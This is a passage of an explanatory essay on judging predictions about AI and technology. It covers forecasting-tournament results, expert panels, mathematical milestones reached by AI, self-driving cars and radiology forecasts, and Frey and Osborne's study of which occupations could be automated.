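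They did this by giving each move to a separate LLM call that saw only what it needed for that move. For every move the system kept asking until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes, and it threw away answers whose form suggested that something had gone wrong. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time. Working alone, it will probably fail within the first hundred moves or so. With voting, if the errors are independent and there is one rival wrong answer, the chance that the right move wins is

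1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where p is the chance that a single answer is right and k is the required lead. With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the error rate falls to about one in 100 million, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is about 99 percent.

The result for the second condition is more mixed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that failures on long puzzles of this kind fit a steady build-up of small random errors better than a collapse of reasoning. This makes it reasonable to extend the curve for one model working alone, and it also explains why the curve stops applying once someone adds error correction.

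Meyerson and colleagues assumed that someone had already divided the task into steps, which is seldom true of real work. Their result refutes the claim that LLM systems cannot execute very long tasks, but it leaves open how well such systems can plan a task that nobody has divided up. Sikka and Sikka grant that several LLMs working together can do more than a single LLM can. Their argument therefore applies only to a single model working within a fixed number of operations, and does not establish a limit on AI agents.

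The third condition is that the limit must matter to the prediction. A model that can't list every possible string of 100 letters could still replace an accountant, who can't list them either. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues that no LLM can avoid false statements altogether. Sandberg accepts that this may be true but denies that it would make LLMs safe, because the result applies equally to people, and people who make mistakes can be dangerous.

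### Base rates and trends

Base rates are the best ground for most everyday dismissals, provided that someone has measured them. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright scored the list in 2002, about 80 percent of the forecasts about computing and communications had come true, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Predictions considered less likely have presumably done worse. The gap between fields makes it hard to apply the overall rate to AI, since skeptics and enthusiasts can each choose the class of forecasts that supports their view.

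Past trends predict progress well until somebody changes the method. The matrix multiplication exponent stayed at 2.376 from 1987 until Andrew Stothers, a doctoral student, lowered it to 2.374 in 2010, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Breakthrough in matrix multiplication* (2011). By 2024 it was down to 2.371. At the average pace since 1987, reaching 2.25 would have taken more than 800 years. Xataka reports that an OpenAI manuscript reached it in one step on 2 October 2026.

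The trend had already looked fragile in 2021, when researchers set a new record and Quanta Magazine reported that the method behind decades of improvements had reached its limit. Any further progress would have to come from a different method, and extrapolating from the old records could not show whether one would be found. Someone relying on a trend should therefore ask what has been producing it and whether that is about to run out.

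### "Nobody knows how to do it"

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. They flew in December 1903. Wilbur later recalled his mistake and said he had distrusted himself ever since, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*. In a letter of May 1900 he had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", but he was discouraged in the summer of 1901, when the brothers' gliders produced about a third of the lift he expected from the published figures. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, took their own measurements, and found that much of the difficulty came from the published figures.

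In 2017, Yudkowsky used Wright's story and Fermi's ten percent to argue that a distant invention and an imminent one feel much the same to almost everyone. A person who says "fifty years" often means "I don't see how to do it", which can be as true two years before the invention as fifty years before.

An invention arrives when the best-informed people can make it work, while most opinions come from people with average knowledge. For more than four years after the Wright brothers' first flight, someone could sincerely have said that nobody knew how to fly. The brothers stopped flying in public in late 1905 to protect their designs, and people began to doubt that they had ever flown. The doubts lasted until Wilbur's demonstrations in France in August 1908, according to The Henry Ford's *Wilbur Wright Flying near the Launching Derrick, Camp d'Auvours, near Le Mans*.

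The other reason is that people judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky asked how long ago the whole field could do no more with neural networks than one graduate student could now do in a week. The most common answer was five years. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, because they no longer have to work on the easy parts. Their sense of difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how hard the same job will be with the tools available five years later.

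These reasons weaken confident claims that a technology is far off, but they don't show that it is near. Yudkowsky agrees that people also said "decades" when the technology really was decades away.

He also proposed a test, which he tried at a conference where well-known AI researchers had been agreeing that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes some common sense to understand. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, a reader has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Programs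 were then getting 50 to 60 percent right, barely better than guessing. The panelist said that they would not reach 80 or 90 percent in two years.

Within months a new method reached about 70 percent, and Yudkowsky suggested that the panelist might be getting nervous. The two-year prediction still held. In February 2019, around the time the two years ran out, OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71 percent on the standard set. Another model reached 90 percent later that year, so a three-year prediction would have been wrong. The dishwasher answer is harder to score because it doesn't specify which kitchen the robot must work in or how many plates it may drop.

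Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about the long term wasn't based on a real model of future progress. He has a point, since someone who claims to know what AI cannot do in ten years should be able to name something it cannot do in two. But asking for the *least* impressive impossible thing makes the test unnecessarily hard. A doctor may be unable to name the lightest weight that a recovering patient can't lift, and still be sure that the patient can't lift a car. A fairer test would ask for several accomplishments of different difficulty, with a probability for each.

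"It sounds like science fiction" is an even weaker reason to dismiss a prediction. Atomic bombs were science fiction in the early 1930s. H. G. Wells had put them in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, but he took the idea from the work of the chemist Frederick Soddy, as UnHerd points out. Novelists borrow from scientists, so a resemblance to a novel is poor evidence that a prediction is false. At most it is a reason to check whether people believe the prediction because it makes a good story.

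### The predictions nobody retells

The stories of Rutherford, Wright and Harrington are famous because the skeptics were wrong. People rarely retell stories about experts who were right to doubt an invention, so a reader who knows only the famous cases will think that skeptics are usually wrong.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could not come close. Simon knew the field as well as anyone alive, so expertise doesn't prevent overly optimistic predictions. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Skeptics were right to doubt Simon's date, though some wrongly said that it would never happen.

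Some promises about atomic energy were also false. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts that when Rutherford's colleagues split the lithium nucleus in 1932, a British newspaper, *Reynolds's*, announced that the electrical power available to mankind might be multiplied 160 times. Nuclear reactors now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, but none of them works by firing protons at lithium. A reader who dismissed the announcement was right, and Rutherford's "moonshine" remark makes more sense as a reply to hopes like this.

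To judge whether someone dismisses too many predictions, we have to count both the true ones they dismissed and the false ones they believed. In an invented example, forecasters make 100 bold predictions and ten come true on time. The table compares someone who dismisses every prediction, someone who believes every prediction, and someone who looks at the grounds for each. The last column counts a wrongly dismissed prediction as five times as bad as a wrongly believed one.

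| Approach | True predictions dismissed | False predictions believed | Total mistakes | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Believe everything | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Look at the grounds | 3 | 12 | 15 | 27 |

A collection of stories about failed skeptics covers only the first column of mistakes, true predictions that were dismissed, and the person who believes everything makes none of those. The person who dismisses everything makes the fewest mistakes in total, which is why blanket skepticism about technology can look wise for so long. The third person comes out ahead only because the weighting treats dismissing a true prediction as worse than believing a false one. Much of the disagreement over who has the better record is about how to weight the two mistakes.

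### How long a dismissal stays good

A dismissal can be correct when someone makes it and out of date a few months later. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions that he had missed, and the manager deleted the post, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom was right to reject the claim, but in May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points can lie exactly one unit apart. By then it was wrong to conclude from Bloom's correction that AI can't solve open Erdős problems.

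Aaronson worded a similar judgment more carefully. In September 2025, he wrote that "right now" AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper in his field that was correct and good, though it could help an expert who got stuck (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, he was discussing OpenAI's AI-written papers on matrix multiplication and a related problem. His statement no longer held, but it hadn't been wrong, because he had limited it to what AI could do when he wrote it.

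Before dismissing a prediction about technology, a person should be able to answer these questions:

- What exactly is the claim, including its date and the level of performance?
- Does the objection apply to every method, or only to the known ones?
- If it rests on an experiment, could someone change the conditions on purpose?
- If the objection is correct, does it affect the outcome that people care about?
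- How often have similar predictions come true, and who chose the comparison?
- What probability is left after all this?
- What result would change the answer, and when is it time to look again?

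## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Several groups now collect forecasts about AI with probabilities and deadlines, and enough deadlines have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers. But some of the best-known people in technology have predicted changes to jobs and transport that came much later than they said or still haven't come.

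### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. The others were experts, mostly in one of the four subjects. (Published accounts disagree about which group had 89 members and which had 80.) Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

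The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by mid-2025. Four of these questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three asked how well AI would do on MATH (competition problems for high school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

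| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters especially. How much this counts against the superforecasters depends on how independent the four results were. If they were fully independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the experts', which would favor the experts by about 65 to one. If the four could only have happened together, the chance would be that of the least likely result, 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts, which would favor the experts by less than four to one. The lower ratio is probably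 closer to the truth, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores.

### Were the experts better forecasters?

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram that year, while the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

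Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

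Anyone judging an AI prediction should therefore first find out where the measured trend leads, and should have a reason for expecting anything faster or slower. The institute had some success with this method. In October 2025 it extended a trend line to estimate that AI systems would match superforecasters on its forecasting test in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an analysis in July 2026 suggested they had already done so. Still, extending a trend can work well on average and miss the few changes that matter most. Someone who extended the record of matrix multiplication would have been right for decades and then missed the jump of October 2026.

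The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people's short-run forecasting accuracy was correlated with their views about long-run dangers, including human extinction, and found correlations that were all close to zero. Whether someone foresaw the Olympiad result is therefore not a good reason to give their views on extinction special weight or to dismiss them.

### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

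In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people regularly. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes forecasts from August and September 2025 of whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The median expert put the chance at 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, and the superforecasters gave similar figures. Experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the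 chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more and another quarter at 10 percent or less.

Those who gave low figures pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, while mathematicians can spend whole careers on a Millennium problem and fail. They also cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years, and some thought AI would need an entirely new design. The Clay Institute's president had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Those who gave high figures often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half.

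On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which gives an AI-generated solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The solution proves that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI had put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the problem, and they solved it within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

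On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

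The median expert gave a one-in-five chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and AI had solved two by November 2026. This looks like a clear underestimate, but a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication, as Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He therefore gave only 2 percent for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. Under this rule, a solution from September 2026 cannot count before late 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as "no" despite the two solutions. The 2030 question could also resolve as "no". The Clay Institute took more than seven years to award its only previous prize, and its president told the BBC that its rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International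 Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Some experts may have given low figures because they expected the Clay Institute to be slow, but that would not explain the other forecasts. In November 2025, a Metaculus page for isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) also showed a median date of December 2059 for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, though only 21 people had contributed to it. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had until recently said 2035, and that a month before the proof, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested that people working with AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that any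 further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Hassabis's estimate, which many on the panel had ignored or dismissed as company talk, was only a few months too early, although a rival company solved the problem.

The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from the research organization Epoch AI. Its first three tiers contain problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on them by 2030, and that 23 percent of the experts expected at least 90 percent. The fourth tier is much harder. The best AI score on it was about 5 percent when Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, and panelists who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium problem cited such low scores. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, QbitAI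 reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

### Later forecasts from the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, before the Millennium proofs. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it happens this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

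People often quote the 2050 figure without the condition. If there is a 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century, the date by which it is more likely than not to have arrived would be around 2057 instead, based on the experts' other figures.

Experts and superforecasters in the same survey also forecast a measurement from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives AI models software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in 80 percent of attempts. The longest time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos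 model. In under three weeks, the longest time horizon had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year. Such figures jump whenever a company releases a strong model, so a single jump is weak evidence of the average pace.

The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 would mean doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to eight by the middle of 2030 would mean doubling only about every three years. The two medians therefore imply that progress would slow sharply at the start of 2027. That could happen, but anyone who expects it should be able to say what would cause it. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, with a median of 2028, although in 2022 they had expected slower progress.

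### Predictions that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals now use many AI tools for reading scans, but they still hire radiologists. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an article in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that American programs offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing, but he still believed he was right about the direction.

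Hinton's advice was worse than his forecast. Even if AI had surpassed radiologists at reading scans by 2021, hospitals might still have needed new radiologists, because someone would have had to deal with patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility. A student who followed his advice in 2016 would have stayed out of a profession with a shortage of workers.

In 2016, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk, head of Tesla, said that more than a million of its cars would be able to work as robotaxis the following year. Neither prediction came true. At the end of 2024, cars that could drive without a person ready to take over provided 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

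Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless car service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, several years before driverless cars made even one in a hundred trips nationally. It would therefore also have been wrong to conclude from their small national share that the cars did not work.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. Amodei replied in October 2025 that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. This is a much narrower claim, since most people had understood him to mean code in general. A forecaster who does not say whose code he means can choose the most favorable interpretation afterwards.

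By September 2026 the website had graded five well-known predictions about AI and counted four as misses. The misses were Hinton's, Amodei's, Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only success was the prediction of an Olympiad gold by 2025. Five cases are too few for a base rate, and the website deliberately selects the most attention-getting predictions. People who want attention or investment have reasons to make bold claims, so their record may be worse than other forecasters'.

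It is too early to judge some of the boldest predictions. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The median expert on the paper's panel expected a much milder effect by 2030. White-collar employment would still grow, but by 2 percent instead of the 6.8 percent that past trends would suggest.

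### Revisions in both directions

By the time Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was later, although the title gave the impression that they expected it in 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, which critics took as a retreat.

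A few months later, both men moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that METR's time horizons had been growing faster than they had assumed. Their estimates of the doubling time fell from five and a half months to four for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland.

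Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had impressed him. This is a weaker reason than the new measurements, because it rests on an impression and nobody can yet check what the right requirement is. He and his colleagues later added two other methods, which use AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

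The authors also compare events with their scenario. In early 2026 they judged that the world was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed, and in their next update they raised this to roughly 70 to 90 percent. Some of their predictions were clearly wrong. They had predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but it had not, and polls showed far less public attention to AI than they had expected.

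Forecasters should change their forecasts when they get new evidence, so a revision doesn't prove that they are incompetent. Revisions that always go the same way are more worrying, because a forecaster who can tell which way she will revise next should make the revision now. The repeated surveys of AI researchers look worse by this standard. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in a 2016 survey and 2060 in a 2022 survey. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, when Grace, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. Much of the evidence of rapid progress had been available before its release, but many researchers had apparently not taken it into account.

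### How the question changes the answer

The 2016 survey also shows how much the answers depend on wording. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2017) asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061. They asked other researchers about occupations instead of tasks, and the median answer was 2138.

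These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, including the task of fitting the others together, so if machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues say the similar gap in the 2023 survey arises because the later date also requires businesses to deploy the machines. This can't be the reason, because both milestones were defined by what was feasible, regardless of adoption. More likely, the occupation question brought particular jobs to mind. Researchers who got it had first estimated dates for jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, and it is easy to think of something in a surgeon's work that a machine would struggle with.

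The 77-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled opinion about the date and worked one out when they saw the question. A skeptic can quote 2138 and a worried person can quote 2061 from the same survey, but neither date is strong evidence about when the machines will arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that even for the same milestone, changing how surveyors ask the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

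The effect can be far larger for small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for the chance as "one in" some number, and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million.

Readers can also misunderstand what a question asked. In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would later say each scenario best matched events. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure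 the candidate will win. The institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

### Capability and diffusion

The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers, to forecast both AI capability and diffusion for 2025. Half of them expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The first five rows are tests of capability.

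| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
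| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted AI capabilities much more accurately than the people in the 2022 tournament, but they had an easier job, since they were looking only a year ahead and knew the recent trends. Those who expected AI to surpass people after 2030 predicted the test results about as accurately as those who expected it sooner.

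The forecasts about revenue and public opinion were further off, and in opposite directions. Even this group, which was unusually convinced that AI was advancing quickly, underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But even with the correct figure and the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have forecast only about $19 billion. So people do not always overestimate how quickly AI will spread. Customers can start paying for a chatbot or a coding tool the day a company releases it, without first dismissing anyone or changing any laws.

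Replacing workers or vehicles takes much longer. Mayland, the superforecaster, compares AI to a battery that charges faster than people can discharge it. He assumed that driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips would double each year from 0.27 percent, reaching about 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. The panel's median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027. Mayland thought such forecasts gave too little weight to factories, regulation and the need to expand city by city. He could turn out to be wrong, but he considered the obstacles that Zimmer and Musk had overlooked.

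Forecasters have underestimated AI most in mathematics, where a computer can check each answer and developers can train a model on millions of attempts. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will not solve a well-defined, checkable problem within a few years. It is a weaker reason to expect equal progress in work where nobody can quickly tell whether the AI did well, such as running a school or negotiating a treaty. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems while still struggling to plan a wedding.

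Hinton had good evidence about image recognition in 2016 but very little about hospitals. A prediction that AI will replace most of an occupation by a certain date needs more support than a high score on a test of the occupation's main skill. The forecaster should also explain who will buy the system, who will be liable for its mistakes, and what workers currently do besides what the test measures.

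## What does the automation of creative work show?

In the 2010s, most researchers who studied automation expected machines to take over driving, warehouse work and office paperwork well before they could write stories or draw pictures. By 2023 anyone could get a story or a picture from a chatbot, while nearly all trucks still had drivers. People now cite this reversal as a reason to distrust experts who say AI cannot do something.

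### Why creative jobs looked safe

The most influential forecast was *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), by an economist and a machine learning specialist at Oxford. It estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations.

Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of AI researchers to label 70 occupations they felt sure about, marking each 1 if they thought computers could do every task in it and 0 if not. They then took nine ratings of what each occupation requires from a US Department of Labor database. Each rating measured a "bottleneck", their term for something they thought would be hard for machines. Three ratings concerned handling objects and working in cramped spaces, and four concerned dealing with people. The other two, originality and knowledge of the fine arts, measured what they called creative intelligence. An algorithm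 learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels, then estimated the probability that each occupation could be automated.

| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Photographers | 2.1% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Painters, sculptors and illustrators | 4.2% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 69% |
| Dishwashers | 77% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% |

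About 47 percent of American workers were in occupations that scored above 70 percent. Frey and Osborne thought computers could take over these occupations in "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not try to predict how many jobs employers would automate.

To check the algorithm, the researchers trained it on half of the marked occupations and tested it on the other half. Given one occupation marked 1 and another marked 0, it ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time. This showed that the nine ratings could reproduce the researchers' opinions, but not that those opinions were right.

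Following the philosopher Margaret Boden, Frey and Osborne argued that the main obstacle to automating creative work was telling a computer which new things were any good. Computers could already produce new things. A program called AARON had made thousands of drawings, and David Cope's EMI software composed music in the style of particular composers. But for a computer to judge such work, a programmer would have to state people's creative values clearly enough to write them into a program, and those values vary between cultures and change over time.

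Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative jobs in the coming decades "in the absence of engineering solutions" to this problem. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they recalled this condition as "in the absence of major unforeseen leaps". Under either wording, the forecast is hard to use without knowing how likely such a solution or leap was, and they had declined to predict how long any bottleneck would last.

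In *Creativity vs. Robots*, a report for the British innovation charity Nesta, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015) applied the method to creativity. They marked 120 occupations as creative or not and had an algorithm score the rest, which put 21 percent of American workers in highly creative jobs. According to the 2013 probabilities, 86 percent of these workers were at low or no risk of automation, and none were at high risk. In Britain, 87 percent of workers in highly creative jobs were at low or no risk.

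Much of this result was built into the method. High ratings for originality and fine arts helped an occupation count as creative in 2015 and had already helped it count as hard to automate in 2013. The two scores were therefore likely to agree whether or not creative work is really hard to automate. The report's conclusion also left out the condition about engineering solutions. The conclusion recommended that governments help workers who lost their jobs to automation move into creative professions.

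### What changed

Engineers got past the creative bottleneck by training a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of finished writing, without writing down what makes a story good. Suppose a passage begins "She opened the letter and her hands began to". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the author wrote "shake", the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "shake" slightly more probable. After a vast number of these corrections, the model has learned grammar, the conventions of plots and the habits of particular authors, because these help it predict the next word.

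Developers trained many image generators on pictures with captions. They added random noise to each picture and trained a model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. Such a model can start from pure noise and a new caption and produce a picture that nobody has made before.

Developers also asked people to choose which of two answers they liked better, and trained the language models to produce more of what people preferred. People didn't have to explain their choices, but those choices supplied much of the judgment that Frey and Osborne had expected a programmer to spell out.

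They had come close to the idea in 2013, when they described how Google Translate learned from United Nations documents that people had already translated. They also wrote that a computer could in principle make a subtle joke if it had a rich enough store of knowledge and a way to measure subtlety. But they did not apply the idea to novels and paintings, although people had already made millions of them.

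Physical work had no such store of data. The internet has many photographs of clean kitchens but very few records of the grip, force and timing someone used to wash the dishes. Mistakes also matter more in physical work. Frey and Osborne pointed out in 2023 that people can delete a bad text or image but cannot undo a fatal traffic accident.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had already observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around was hard and perhaps impossible. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement. People do these things without noticing how hard they are, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work. In 2013, the paradox was a reason to doubt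 that robots would soon replace cleaners, but no particular reason to expect that computers would soon illustrate books.

### What Frey and Osborne withdrew

In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne partly withdrew their earlier claims about creative and social work. They accepted that AI could now do creative tasks that recombine existing ideas. They also thought it might replace people in many remote social tasks, though companies would hesitate to trust it with important customers because it made things up.

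They still expected people to keep work that depends on meeting in person, physical work in cluttered surroundings, and work that needs real originality. AI might write another Batman plot, they said, but would not come up with Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*. They also asked what prompt could have led a model to Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he presented as sculpture.

They had reasons to think these limits would last. Models had already used much of the text on the internet, and training them was very expensive. Models trained on the whole internet also tended to produce ordinary work. Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, summed this up as "average input yields average output".

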